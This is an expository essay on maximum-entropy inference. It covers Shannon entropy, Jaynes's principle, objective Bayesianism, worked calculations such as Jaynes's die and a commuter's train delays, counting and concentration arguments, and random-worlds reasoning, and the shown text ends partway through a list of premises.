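# Maximum-entropy inference: how it turns partial information into degrees of belief, and where it fails

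## Degrees of belief, constraints and entropy

The principle of maximum entropy, or maxent, is a rule for assigning probabilities from partial evidence. The American physicist Edwin T. Jaynes stated it in 1957. Partial evidence usually fits many probability distributions, and maxent picks the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Physicists, engineers and statisticians took up the rule quickly. Philosophers have since built a theory of rational belief on it, and researchers in artificial intelligence have used it to draw conclusions from incomplete knowledge. Its defenders hold that choosing any other distribution means assuming something one does not know. Critics answer that maxent brings in assumptions of its own, and they point to cases in which its answers look wrong.

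### States and degrees of belief

A degree of belief is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly someone believes a proposition. Assigning these numbers starts with listing the states, which are the mutually exclusive, most specific possibilities that the problem distinguishes. For a commuter who cares only about whether it will rain tomorrow and whether the train will be late, there are four states: rain and a late train, rain and an on-time train, no rain and a late train, and no rain and an on-time train. Every proposition the commuter can express is a set of states. For example, "it rains" is the set of the two rainy states. A probability distribution assigns each state a non-negative number so that the numbers sum to 1. The degree of belief in a proposition is the sum of the numbers assigned to its states.

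The best-known argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability is that breaking those laws can lead a person to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example. Someone believes A to degree 0.75 and not-A to degree 0.30, so they pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. The tickets cost $105 together and exactly one of them pays, so the buyer loses $5 whether or not A is true. The argument assumes that people bet according to their beliefs. That assumption can fail, since a person who hates gambling may refuse a good bet. But the disputes over maxent are mostly among people who already accept the laws of probability.

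Those laws barely constrain what the commuter should believe. They permit a probability of 0.25 for each state, but also 0.97 for rain and a late train. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that the axioms leave the initial assignment open, apart from giving 1 to the whole set of states and 0 to the empty set.

### What evidence rules out

Evidence places constraints on the probabilities. If the commuter trusts a forecast that gives rain a 70 per cent chance, the constraint is P(rain) = 0.7. A constraint can also fix an average, such as the expected delay in minutes. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, required only that the information be "testable", meaning that there is a procedure for determining whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. "There is at least a 90 per cent probability that the quantity exceeds 10" is testable,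 but a report that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might exceed 100 is not, even if Jones is a shrewd judge and his pleasure is some sort of evidence.

Constraints rarely determine a single distribution. With P(rain) = 0.7, the two rainy states must share 0.7 and the two dry states 0.3, but the commuter may split each share in any way, so one permitted distribution makes the train certain to be late and another makes it certain to be on time. Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, pictures the three-state case as a triangle in which every point is a distribution and every corner is certainty about one state. Evidence restricts the permitted distributions to a region of the triangle, which he takes to be convex, so that any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. A cautious reasoner could accept only what holds throughout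 the region. This is entailment, and on the commuter's evidence it yields nothing about the train, because the probability of a delay could be anything from 0 to 1.

### The principle of indifference

The oldest way to go further is to treat the possibilities alike unless there is a reason not to. In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all "equally possible" cases. John Maynard Keynes later named the underlying idea the principle of indifference. It states that if there is no known reason to predict one alternative rather than another, they have equal probability relative to that knowledge. Keynes criticised the principle, and one standard objection is that it is circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people rarely have no evidence at all (everybody knows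 a good deal about coins), so the principle usually has to rely on evidence that is symmetrically balanced between the outcomes. It is hard to say what "balanced" means except that the outcomes are equally probable given the evidence.

Williamson distinguishes three versions by strength. The weakest requires equal probabilities only when there is no evidence at all. A stronger version requires them whenever the evidence treats every state symmetrically, and the strongest requires them whenever they are compatible with the evidence. The last two give different results if, for example, there are three states and the evidence puts the probability of one of them somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9. This evidence does not treat the states symmetrically, but it is compatible with a probability of 1/3 for each, so only the strongest version requires equal probabilities.

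None of the three versions covers evidence that favors some outcomes over others without fixing every probability. The commuter's forecast is a mild example. Equal probabilities would put rain at 0.5, which contradicts the forecast, but the forecast does not distinguish between the two rainy states or between the two dry ones. The obvious fix is to split the probability equally within each pair, which gives 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15.

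The repair fails when the evidence is an average. Suppose the train can be 0, 10 or 20 minutes late, and the commuter knows only that the expected delay is 5 minutes. Probabilities of 0.75, 0 and 0.25 fit, and so do 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The evidence bears differently on each of the three states, so there is no pair to be indifferent between. The commuter needs a way to compare whole distributions and find the one that comes closest to treating the states alike while matching the average.

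### Entropy

The measure that Jaynes used for this comparison came from communications engineering. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted to know how much information a source of messages produces. He posed the question this way: if the probabilities of a set of events are known, and nothing else is, how uncertain are we of the outcome? His answer was the entropy

H(P) = −Σ P(s) log P(s),

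where the sum runs over the states and a state with probability 0 contributes nothing. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit.

For a fair coin, H = −(0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, H = −(0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1), which is about 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. The quantity −log P(s) measures how surprising a state is, and it is larger for less probable states. For the biased coin, it is 3.32 bits for tails and 0.15 bits for heads. Entropy is the average surprise, weighted by each outcome's probability. The biased coin has low entropy because it nearly always lands heads, and a coin certain to land heads has an entropy of 0.

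Shannon supported the formula with three requirements. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities. When outcomes are equally probable, it should grow with their number. It should also be the same whether a choice is made in one step or in stages. In his example of the last requirement, one can choose directly among three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, or first choose between two options with equal probability and then, half the time, choose again with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The uncertainty of the direct choice should equal the uncertainty of the first staged choice plus half that of the second, and the entropy formula gives 1.459 bits for both calculations. Shannon proved that only −K Σ P(s) log P(s), with K a positive constant that sets the unit, meets all three requirements.

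Shannon offered the theorem chiefly to make his definitions plausible, and wrote that their real justification lay in their implications. He also started from known probabilities, such as the frequency of the letter E in English, and used entropy to measure the uncertainty that remains. Using entropy to decide what the probabilities should be is a further step, which the theorem alone does not justify.

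Two properties that Shannon listed make the step tempting, though. For a given number n of states, entropy reaches its maximum, log n, when all of them are equally probable. And any shift that brings two unequal probabilities closer together raises it. With no constraints, then, maximising entropy simply returns the principle of indifference, and with constraints it still ranks the distributions that remain. Here are four distributions that all give the train an expected delay of 5 minutes:

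| No delay | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.811 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.295 |
| 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 1.300 |

The last row is the maximum-entropy distribution, which comes from a short calculation with an exponential formula. Its entropy is only 0.005 bits higher than that of the row above. Entropy changes slowly near its maximum, so a commuter who chose 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would be only slightly more opinionated by this measure. The maximum is still unique because entropy is strictly concave, meaning that a mixture of two different distributions always has more entropy than the corresponding average of their entropies. If two distributions in a convex region tied for the maximum, their mixture would also lie in the region and have more entropy than either.

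Relative entropy is the companion measure. It gives the departure of a distribution P from a reference distribution Q as Σ P(s) log(P(s)/Q(s)), which is 0 when the two agree and positive otherwise. If Q is uniform over n states, every Q(s) is 1/n, and the sum becomes log n + Σ P(s) log P(s), that is, log n − H(P). Since log n is fixed, the distribution with the least relative entropy to the uniform one is also the distribution with the greatest entropy. The 90:10 coin, for instance, departs from the fair coin by 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. (Readers who go back to Shannon's paper should know that he used "relative entropy" for something else, the ratio of a source's entropy to the largest it could have with the same symbols.)

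### Jaynes's principle and its three jobs

Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton University library as a graduate student in statistical mechanics, which derives the bulk behaviour of matter from the statistics of its particles. According to Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, he considered it the most important work by any scientist since Paul Dirac's equation for the electron. In the 1957 paper he argued that the usual rules of statistical mechanics follow from a general rule of inference. Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, quotes his rule that anyone reasoning from incomplete evidence must adopt the distribution that "has maximum entropy subject to whatever is known". Jaynes called this the only unbiased assignment we can make, because any other would arbitrarily assume information we lack. He described the maximum-entropy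 distribution as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

The passage conflates a mathematical result with a claim about rationality. In cases like the commuter's, one permitted distribution provably has more entropy than all the others. The claim that a reasoner who picks a different distribution has thereby assumed something unwarranted is much stronger, and it needs an argument that entropy is the right measure of commitment. Most of the literature on maxent concerns that argument or tries to do without it.

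People also use maxent for three purposes, and an argument that supports one use may not support the others.

One use of maximum entropy is to choose an initial distribution. Jaynes illustrates it with an impurity atom that may sit at any of n positions in a crystal. X-ray experiments have shown a moderate preference for some positions, with a certain cosine function of position averaging 0.3. Maximising entropy under that constraint gives a probability for each position. Jaynes treats this distribution as a prior, which he then updates by Bayes' theorem using data from neutrons fired at the crystal. Before any neutron data arrive, the prior gives a 0.48 chance that the crystal reflects a neutron, barely below the 0.50 that a uniform distribution would give. A stronger preference, with a measured average of 0.95, would have lowered the chance to 0.09.

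Entropy methods can also update a distribution that someone already holds. For example, past experience might give the commuter degrees of belief of 0.4 in rain and a late train, 0.1 in rain and a punctual one, 0.1 in a dry day and a late train, and 0.4 in a dry day and a punctual one. The forecast then fixes rain at 0.7. Maximising entropy afresh would give 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, discarding what the commuter had learned about trains. Minimum relative entropy updating instead chooses the distribution that satisfies the forecast and departs least from the old one, which is 0.56, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.24. This keeps the odds of a delay given rain at four to one. The familiar Bayesian rule, conditioning, replaces P(A) with P(A | E) once one learns that the event E is true. The forecast does not tell the commuter that any event among the four states is true, so conditioning on such an event cannot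 incorporate it.

The remaining job is to draw conclusions from a knowledge base, a set of probability statements such as a designer might put into a reasoning program. Suppose it contains only P(rain) = 0.7 and P(late) = 0.6. These statements entail only that the probability of rain and a late train together is between 0.3 and 0.6. Maxent gives 0.42, the product of the two. Shannon also showed that the joint entropy of two variables is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and equals the sum only if they are independent. Here the statements fix the separate entropies, so the joint entropy is greatest under independence. For Jaynes, 0.42 is sensible because any correlation between rain and delays would be information that the knowledge base does not contain. A sceptic will reply that independence is also a substantive claim, and a doubtful one for rain and trains.

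### Objective Bayesianism

Bayesians model rational belief with probabilities, but they disagree about how far reason constrains a person's prior, the probabilities they start with. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians think that what one should believe is largely fixed by the evidence, together with a rule for staying neutral about what the evidence leaves open. Maxent is the most developed candidate for that rule.

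Williamson, a leading defender of the position, states it as three norms. The structural norm requires degrees of belief to satisfy the laws of probability, so that belief in a black card equals belief in a spade plus belief in a club. The evidential norm requires them to fit the evidence, and in particular to match empirical probabilities where one has evidence of these. For example, someone who establishes that a pack is complete should believe to degree 0.25 that the next card is a club. The equivocation norm requires degrees of belief to be otherwise as even as possible between the basic possibilities. Suppose one knows only that an experiment has four possible outcomes and that the first has an empirical probability of 0.1. The evidential norm sets belief in that outcome at 0.1, the structural norm leaves 0.9 for the others, and the equivocation norm gives each of them 0.3. Maxent makes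 the equivocation norm precise by selecting the distribution with the greatest entropy among those the evidence permits.

How even a distribution is depends on what one counts as a basic possibility. The commuter who knows only the forecast believes to degree 0.5 that the train will be late, because "late" and "on time" are counted as the two possibilities. Splitting "late" into "slightly late" and "very late" would have raised that degree to two thirds. Williamson grants that this threatens the scheme's objectivity and responds by tying the possibilities to the reasoner's language.

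Jaynes would have accepted much of this, but not the evidential norm as it stands, because, as Williamson notes, he rejected the idea of empirical probabilities. He thought a probability describes a state of knowledge, not a property of a physical object such as a coin or a crystal. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), he argued that probabilities need not correspond to physical influences or "propensities" and are more useful as logical inferences about individual cases. He considered them objective because of a consistency requirement he had set out in 1968, that a reasoner should assign identical priors to problems with identical prior information.

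The disagreement affects what a constraint is. When Williamson's reasoner adopts P(rain) = 0.7, the number is an estimate of something in the world, so it can be wrong and further observation can correct it. For Jaynes, the number is part of the information the reasoner starts from, and it makes no sense to ask whether 0.7 is the true probability of rain. He therefore needs a different explanation of why a measured average, like the 0.3 from the X-ray experiments, can fix an expected value in somebody's beliefs.

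## How a maximum-entropy distribution is calculated

Calculus proves that the distribution 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116 has the most entropy of all those with an expected delay of 5 minutes, which is all the commuter knows. The table compares only four of these infinitely many distributions. The calculation also gives a formula that works for any evidence that fixes expected values.

### The exponential form

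Let f(s) be the quantity whose average the evidence fixes, and let F be that average. For the commuter, f(s) is the delay in state s and F is 5. A constraint such as P(rain) = 0.7 can be written in the same form. If f(s) is 1 in the rainy states and 0 in the dry ones, its average is the probability of rain.

The task is to maximise H(P) = −Σ P(s) log P(s) while keeping Σ P(s) = 1 and Σ P(s) f(s) = F. From here on, log means the natural logarithm, which simplifies the derivatives, and the unit of entropy is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Lagrange's method adds each condition to the entropy with an unknown coefficient, called a multiplier:

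L = −Σ P(s) log P(s) + α(Σ P(s) − 1) + λ(Σ P(s) f(s) − F).

For any distribution that meets both conditions the added terms are zero, so L is just the entropy. At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each P(s) is zero. The derivative of −P log P is −log P − 1, so for every state

−log P(s) − 1 + α + λ f(s) = 0,

which rearranges to P(s) = exp(α − 1) × exp(λ f(s)). The first factor is the same for every state, and all it does is make the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing by the total does the same job, so α can go:

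P(s) = exp(λ f(s)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(λ f(s)).

Each state s has a weight, exp(λ f(s)). Its probability is that weight divided by the total weight, Z. If λ is 0, all the weights are 1 and the distribution is uniform. A positive λ shifts probability towards states where f is large, and a negative λ towards states where f is small.

In the commuter example, each extra 10 minutes of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor, x = exp(10λ), so the weights for delays of 0, 10 and 20 minutes are 1, x and x². An average delay of 5 minutes requires 10x + 20x² = 5(1 + x + x²), which simplifies to 3x² + x − 1 = 0. The positive root is 0.434, so the weights are 1, 0.434 and 0.189. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 1.623, gives probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116.

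With several fixed averages, the exponent becomes a sum, λ₁f₁(s) + λ₂f₂(s) and so on, with one multiplier for each average. Physicists knew this formula long before Jaynes. When f is energy, the formula gives the Gibbs distribution of statistical mechanics, and Z is the partition function. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, still obtain Gibbs distributions by fixing the mean energy and maximising entropy, though they describe the resulting link between inference and thermodynamics as heuristic.

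Setting derivatives to zero only finds a candidate. CWI's *Maximum Entropy*, a lecture from the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, fills the gap with a proof that starts by assuming the answer. Let P be the exponential distribution and Q any other distribution with the same average of f. Since log P(s) equals λ f(s) − log Z, its average depends only on the average of f, and so is the same under Q as under P. It follows that

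H(P) − H(Q) = Σ Q(s) log(Q(s)/P(s)).

The right-hand side is the relative entropy of Q to P, which is positive unless the two are identical. So P has higher entropy than any other distribution that meets the constraints, and the difference is that distribution's relative entropy to P. In the commuter's table, this difference was 0.005 bits for the distribution 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

### Finding the multipliers

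The remaining step is to find the λ that makes the average of f equal F. The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the average of f, so λ must satisfy d log Z/dλ = F. The second derivative is the variance of f, which is positive as long as f takes more than one value. The average therefore always increases with λ, and at most one λ can give F. If a guess for λ gives too low an average, the correct λ is higher.

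Each constraint gives one such equation, and the multipliers must satisfy them all at once. This is equivalent to minimizing log Z − Σ λₖFₖ over the multipliers. The function is convex, so a program that keeps stepping downhill cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest point. Computing Z takes the most work, because it is a sum over all the states, and the number of states doubles with every added yes-or-no proposition.

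Jaynes pointed out that if the existing distribution already predicts a new average, the multiplier for that average is 0 and the distribution does not change. A reasoner therefore need not check beforehand whether pieces of evidence overlap. If the pieces contradict each other, no multipliers solve the equations and the method gives no distribution.

Evidence often sets only a bound on an average. *On the existence and characterization of the maxent distribution* (Ishwar and Moulin) shows that the solution keeps its exponential form, and that a bound has a multiplier of 0 if the solution's average is not exactly at the bound. Someone who learns that a die's average is at least 3 should still give every face a probability of 1/6, because the uniform distribution already averages 3.5. Learning that the average is at least 4.5 has the same effect as learning that it is exactly 4.5.

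### Jaynes's die

Jaynes introduced the best-known example in the subject in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962. Someone has tossed a die a very large number of times and reports only that the average was 4.5. A fair die would average about 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss. Jaynes took the observed average as the expected value for that toss, a step that critics have disputed.

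If x stands for exp(λ), face n has weight xⁿ. The average is 3.5 when x is 1, 4.42 when x is 1.4, 4.501 when x is 1.45 and 4.58 when x is 1.5, so an average of 4.5 requires x just below 1.45. A standard root-finding routine in *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*, a teaching notebook from Predictive Science Lab, reaches λ = 0.3710 in ten iterations, which makes x about 1.449.

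| Face | Weight | Probability | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.449 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 2.100 | 0.079 | 0.158 |
| 3 | 3.044 | 0.114 | 0.342 |
| 4 | 4.411 | 0.165 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 6.393 | 0.240 | 1.199 |
| 6 | 9.265 | 0.347 | 2.085 |
| Total | 26.66 | 1 | 4.5 |

Each face is about 45 per cent more probable than the one below it. The entropy of any distribution of this form is log Z − λF, which here is 3.2833 − 1.6697, or 1.614 nats. A fair die has an entropy of log 6, or 1.792 nats. Learning the average reduces the uncertainty to roughly that of a fair choice among five outcomes.

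How much should anyone trust these numbers? The CWI lecture calls them a first and rather wild guess, since a die that shows only fours and fives, equally often, also averages 4.5. The exponential shape itself depends on having chosen Shannon's measure. Another measure, called logical entropy, is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Maximising that instead, with the formula in *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021), gives probabilities that rise in a straight line, from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six. For an average of 5 it gives ones and twos a probability of exactly 0, whereas maxent gives them 0.0205 and 0.0385. This is a real advantage of the exponential form. An exponential is never zero, so maxent treats a face as impossible only if the evidence does, as an average of exactly 6 would. (In that extreme case no finite λ works, and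 one has to drop the excluded faces first.)

The digits also look more precise than they are. Van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, applied the same constraint to beliefs about the die's physical chances rather than the next toss. The probability of a six rose from 0.347 to 0.380, with a standard deviation of 0.214. Van Enk concluded that arguing over which figure is more reasonable is somewhat futile.

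### One solution, several or none

Whether maxent has a single answer depends on the shape of the set of permitted distributions. Fixed averages and bounds on averages always give convex sets, in which no two distributions can tie for the maximum because entropy is strictly concave. To guarantee that a maximum exists, the set must also be closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. When there are finitely many states, entropy varies continuously with the probabilities, so it always reaches a maximum on a nonempty closed set.

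Evidence that two propositions are independent makes the set of allowed distributions non-convex. Suppose that exactly one of A and B is true with probability 0.9. On that evidence alone, maxent gives 0.45 to each of the two states where exactly one is true and 0.05 to each of the other two. A and B are then far from independent, since B has probability 0.1 if A is true and 0.9 if A is false.

If we also know that A and B are independent, they can differ that reliably only if one is nearly certain to be true and the other nearly certain to be false. Two distributions then tie for the highest entropy, 0.413 nats. One has P(A) = 0.947 and P(B) = 0.053, and the other swaps these numbers. An equal mixture of the two has higher entropy, 1.018 nats, but it is the earlier distribution, in which A and B are not independent. *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (Caticha, 2021)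 allows for such ties, describing maxent as a ranking in which several distributions may share the top place. The ranking does not help a reasoner choose between the two, though here the choice determines whether to be nearly certain that A is true or nearly certain that it is false.

If the only evidence is that A and B are *not* independent, no maximum-entropy distribution exists. A reasoner could give 0.26 to each of the two states where A and B agree and 0.24 to each of the others. Probabilities of 0.251 and 0.249 would have more entropy, 0.2501 and 0.2499 more still, and so on. These distributions approach the uniform distribution, which has the most entropy but is excluded because it makes A and B independent.

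### Independence as a default

Maxent can also make propositions independent when the constraints don't require it. With only P(rain) = 0.7 and P(late) = 0.6 in the knowledge base, the probability of rain and a late train together came out as 0.42, the product of the two. Each proposition has its own multiplier, and exp(λ₁ + λ₂) = exp(λ₁) exp(λ₂), so a state's weight is a factor for rain times a factor for lateness, which makes the two independent.

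The factor for each proposition is its odds, which are 0.7/0.3, or 2.333, for rain and 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for a late train. Multiplying the factors gives weights of 3.5 for rain and a late train, 2.333 for rain alone, 1.5 for a late train alone and 1 for neither. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z = 8.333, gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. Because the weights factor in this way, learning that it rains leaves the probability of a late train at 0.6.

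Nothing in the evidence supports this independence; the method supplies it by default. A commuter who has compared years of weather records with timetables and found no connection gets 0.42, and so does one who has never looked, so the distribution is the same for both. For the second commuter, it is a starting point that further evidence can change. Adding the constraint P(rain and late) = 0.5 introduces a third multiplier and removes the independence. In a richer example from Jaynes, fixing how often each pair of adjacent letters occurs leads, for long messages, to a Markov chain, in which each letter's probability depends on the one before it.

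Whether two propositions are independent by default also depends on how many states belong to each combination of them. For a six-sided die, suppose the evidence is that an even number has probability 0.5 and a number above three has probability 0.5. The uniform distribution satisfies both constraints, so maxent selects it. But two of the six faces are both even and above three, so that combination has probability 1/3, whereas independence would require 1/4. Rain and lateness are independent in the commuter's case because each of their four combinations is exactly one state.

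### Continuous quantities

For a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as a length, an integral replaces the sum, and the entropy of a density p is −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. The formula treats equal intervals of x alike, which is itself a choice of reference scale. The exponential form carries over, and three familiar distributions drop out of it:

- On an interval from a to b with no further constraint, the exponent is constant and the distribution is uniform.
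- On the positive numbers with a fixed mean, the exponent is linear in x and the distribution is exponential.
- On the whole real line with a fixed mean and variance, the exponent is quadratic in x and the distribution is normal, the bell curve.

A maximum-entropy distribution on the whole real line may not exist, even when the evidence is consistent. *Information functionals and the notion of (un)certainty* (2007) lists the simplest case, in which only the mean is known. A uniform distribution from −a to a has mean 0 and entropy log(2a), which grows without limit as a increases.

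The calculation can also fail when entropy has an upper limit, as it does for a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) of 1. The exponent now needs a term in x³, which makes the density grow without limit in one direction unless its multiplier is 0. But a multiplier of 0 gives the normal distribution, whose skewness is 0. Distributions with the required skewness can get as close as one likes to the entropy of the normal distribution with the same variance, 1.419 nats, but cannot reach it. For example, moving one millionth of the normal distribution's probability to a small bump around x = 100 adds about 1 to the average of x³ and only 0.01 to the average of x², so slight adjustments elsewhere restore the mean and variance. Moving a billionth to x = 1,000 instead has the same effect on the skewness with even less disturbance, and smaller bumps farther out bring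 the entropy even closer to the limit.

Restricting x to a finite interval restores a unique maximum. But when the interval is wide, the solution has its tiny bump against the upper end, so the probability of extreme values depends on where the reasoner cut off the range.

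## The argument from counting possibilities

The exponential formula finds the distribution with the most entropy, but it doesn't explain why the commuter should choose that distribution. Counting gives a reason that doesn't rely on ideas about information or uncertainty. Among the distributions that fit the evidence, the one with the most entropy matches the frequencies that can arise in the greatest number of ways. Physicists reasoned like this long before Jaynes. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) traces the method to equilibrium statistical mechanics, which describes a mass of particles by a few large-scale quantities that depend on the particles' exact states. A vast number of exact states give the same values for these quantities, and the theory predicts the behaviour that nearly all of those states share.

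### Counting sequences

Suppose the commuter takes ten trains and the delays average 5 minutes. The total delay is then 50 minutes, and only three sets of counts give that total.

| On time | 10 minutes late | 20 minutes late | Number of sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 252 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 840 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 360 |

The last column is the number of orders in which the ten trains could have produced each row's counts, which is 10! divided by the factorials of the three counts. The middle row accounts for 840 of the 1,452 sequences, and its frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the closest of the three to the maxent answer of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. The gap between rows is much larger with 100 trains, where the most common counts are 62, 26 and 12. About 150 million times as many sequences produce those counts as produce 50 punctual trains and 50 that are 10 minutes late.

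Entropy appears when N, the number of trials, is large. Let W be the number of sequences in which each state s takes up a share P(s) of the trials. Then

log W = log N! − Σ log (N P(s))!

Stirling's approximation replaces log m! with m log m − m. The shares sum to 1, so the terms without logarithms cancel, and so do the terms in N log N. What remains is

log W ≈ −N Σ P(s) log P(s) = N H(P).

So W is roughly exp(N H). For the 62, 26 and 12 pattern this estimate is about 90 times too high, but with three states that error factor grows only in proportion to N, while the ratio between the W values of patterns with different entropy grows exponentially. The entropy of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is 0.005 bits below the maximum, a difference that looked negligible earlier, but over 10,000 trains it amounts to a factor of more than a hundred trillion in W.

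### The concentration theorem

In *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, written in 1979, Jaynes (1989) worked out how tightly the sequences cluster. Among all sequences of N trials that satisfy the constraints, 2N(Hmax − H) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution when N is large, where H is the entropy of a sequence's frequencies and Hmax is the highest entropy the constraints allow. A chi-squared distribution is the distribution of a sum of squares of independent standard normal variables, and the number of variables is its "degrees of freedom". It arises here because entropy falls quadratically near its peak, so exp(N H) falls like a bell curve in every direction in which the constraints allow the frequencies to vary.

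For the die that averaged 4.5, the six frequencies must sum to 1 and give the right average, which leaves four degrees of freedom. A chi-squared variable with four degrees of freedom is below 9.49 with probability 0.95. With N = 1000, 95 per cent of the admissible sequences therefore have an entropy within 9.49/2000, or 0.0047, of the maximum, between about 1.609 and 1.614 nats. Only one in 10,000 falls below 1.602. About 95 per cent of the sequences contain between 327 and 368 sixes, and maxent predicts 347.

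The theorem also gives anyone who accepts the counting a reason to prefer Shannon's entropy measure that does not depend on his three requirements. The straight-line probabilities that logical entropy gave for this die have a Shannon entropy of 1.595 nats, and fewer than one admissible sequence in four million has an entropy that low.

### One trial out of many

A companion result, the conditional limit theorem of the information theorists Jan Van Campenhout and Thomas Cover, concerns a single trial. Suppose N independent draws come from a distribution Q, and all one learns is the average of some quantity over those draws. As N grows, the probabilities for any one draw, given that average, approach the distribution that meets the constraint and has the least relative entropy to Q. If Q is uniform, that is the maxent distribution. Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical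 Coding Game*, proved stronger theorems that include both this result and Jaynes's.

This again follows from counting possibilities, now weighted by Q. Blumenthal and colleagues derive it from Sanov's theorem. Under that theorem, the probability that N draws from Q show frequencies P shrinks roughly as exp(−N × the relative entropy of P to Q). When N is large, the frequencies closest to Q therefore have nearly all the probability among those that fit the evidence.

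The commuter's trains are an example of this convergence. If all sequences with an average delay of 5 minutes are equally probable, the probabilities for the delay of any one train in the run are as follows.

| Trains in the run | On time | 10 minutes late | 20 minutes late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.285 | 0.107 |
| Limit | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 |

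### Random worlds

In artificial intelligence, Grove, Halpern and Koller's *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* uses the same counting to assign degrees of belief. It starts from a knowledge base that may mix general laws, statistics and facts about individuals, such as "all patients with hepatitis have jaundice", "80 per cent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis" and "Eric has jaundice". For a domain of N individuals, a world is a complete description of which individuals have each property, which pairs stand in each relation, and whom each name denotes. The method gives all worlds the same probability, then discards those that contradict the knowledge base. The degree of belief in a sentence is the fraction of the remaining worlds in which it is true. Since N is usually unknown but large, the method takes the value that this fraction approaches as N grows.

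Statistics in the knowledge base need to hold only approximately, within a tolerance that shrinks to zero after N has gone to infinity. If they had to hold exactly, "80 per cent" would imply that the number of patients with jaundice is a multiple of five.

Suppose the knowledge base contains only the statement that at most 30 per cent of patients have a fever, and the question is whether Eric, a patient, has one. With ten patients, there is 1 way for nobody to have a fever, 10 ways for one patient to have one, 45 for two and 120 for three. Eric is equally likely to be any of the ten, so the degree of belief is (0 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 45 + 0.3 × 120)/176, or 0.261. With 100 patients it is 0.293, and it approaches 0.3 as the number of patients grows. Maxent gives the same answer for the constraint P(fever) ≤ 0.3, since the permitted distribution nearest to uniform has P(fever) = 0.3.

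The agreement holds generally for one-place predicates, which describe one individual at a time, such as "has a fever". A set of k such predicates sorts individuals into 2ᵏ kinds, and the number of worlds with given proportions of each kind grows as exp(N H). Nearly all the worlds that satisfy the knowledge base therefore have proportions close to the maximum-entropy ones. Grove and colleagues prove that the degree of belief about Eric equals the maxent probability, conditional on whatever the knowledge base contains about him. In the hepatitis example, if we add that 25 per cent of patients have blue eyes, Eric has hepatitis with probability 0.8, and both hepatitis and blue eyes with probability 0.2.

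One condition of the theorem is that the maximum is unique. If the evidence is that either at most 30 per cent or at least 70 per cent of patients have a fever, the two options tie, and the random-worlds answer can be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on how the two tolerances compare. Grove and colleagues conclude that no degree of belief exists in this case. Another condition is that the kind of individual in question must have nonzero probability in the maxent distribution. Suppose penguins are a vanishing fraction of all animals, almost no penguins fly, and Tweety is a penguin. Counting worlds gives a degree of belief of 0 that Tweety flies, or 0.5 if the statement about flying is removed. The maxent distribution gives penguins probability 0 in both cases, so it is the same in both and cannot determine the answer.

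Two-place relations such as "x infected y" cause deeper trouble. A relation turns the domain into a network, and an individual can then have exactly one neighbour, or exactly two, or any other number, so the list of possible kinds never ends. In almost all large networks every individual even differs from every other in some describable way. There are no longer finitely many proportions whose entropy one could maximise. Counting worlds still makes sense, but the fraction may not settle down as N grows, and no general procedure can decide whether it does. Grove and colleagues conjecture, without a proof, that the link to maxent cannot survive the step. If they are right, anyone who accepts maxent because of the counting has no reason to accept it for relations. (Other ways of extending maxent to such languages do not rely on this count.)

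### Should every sequence count equally?

The mathematics is sound, so the argument for maxent stands or falls with its premises:

- The evidence concerns a long run of trials or a large population.
- All the sequences or worlds that fit the evidence are equally probable.
- What to believe about a single case is what holds on average across those sequences or worlds.

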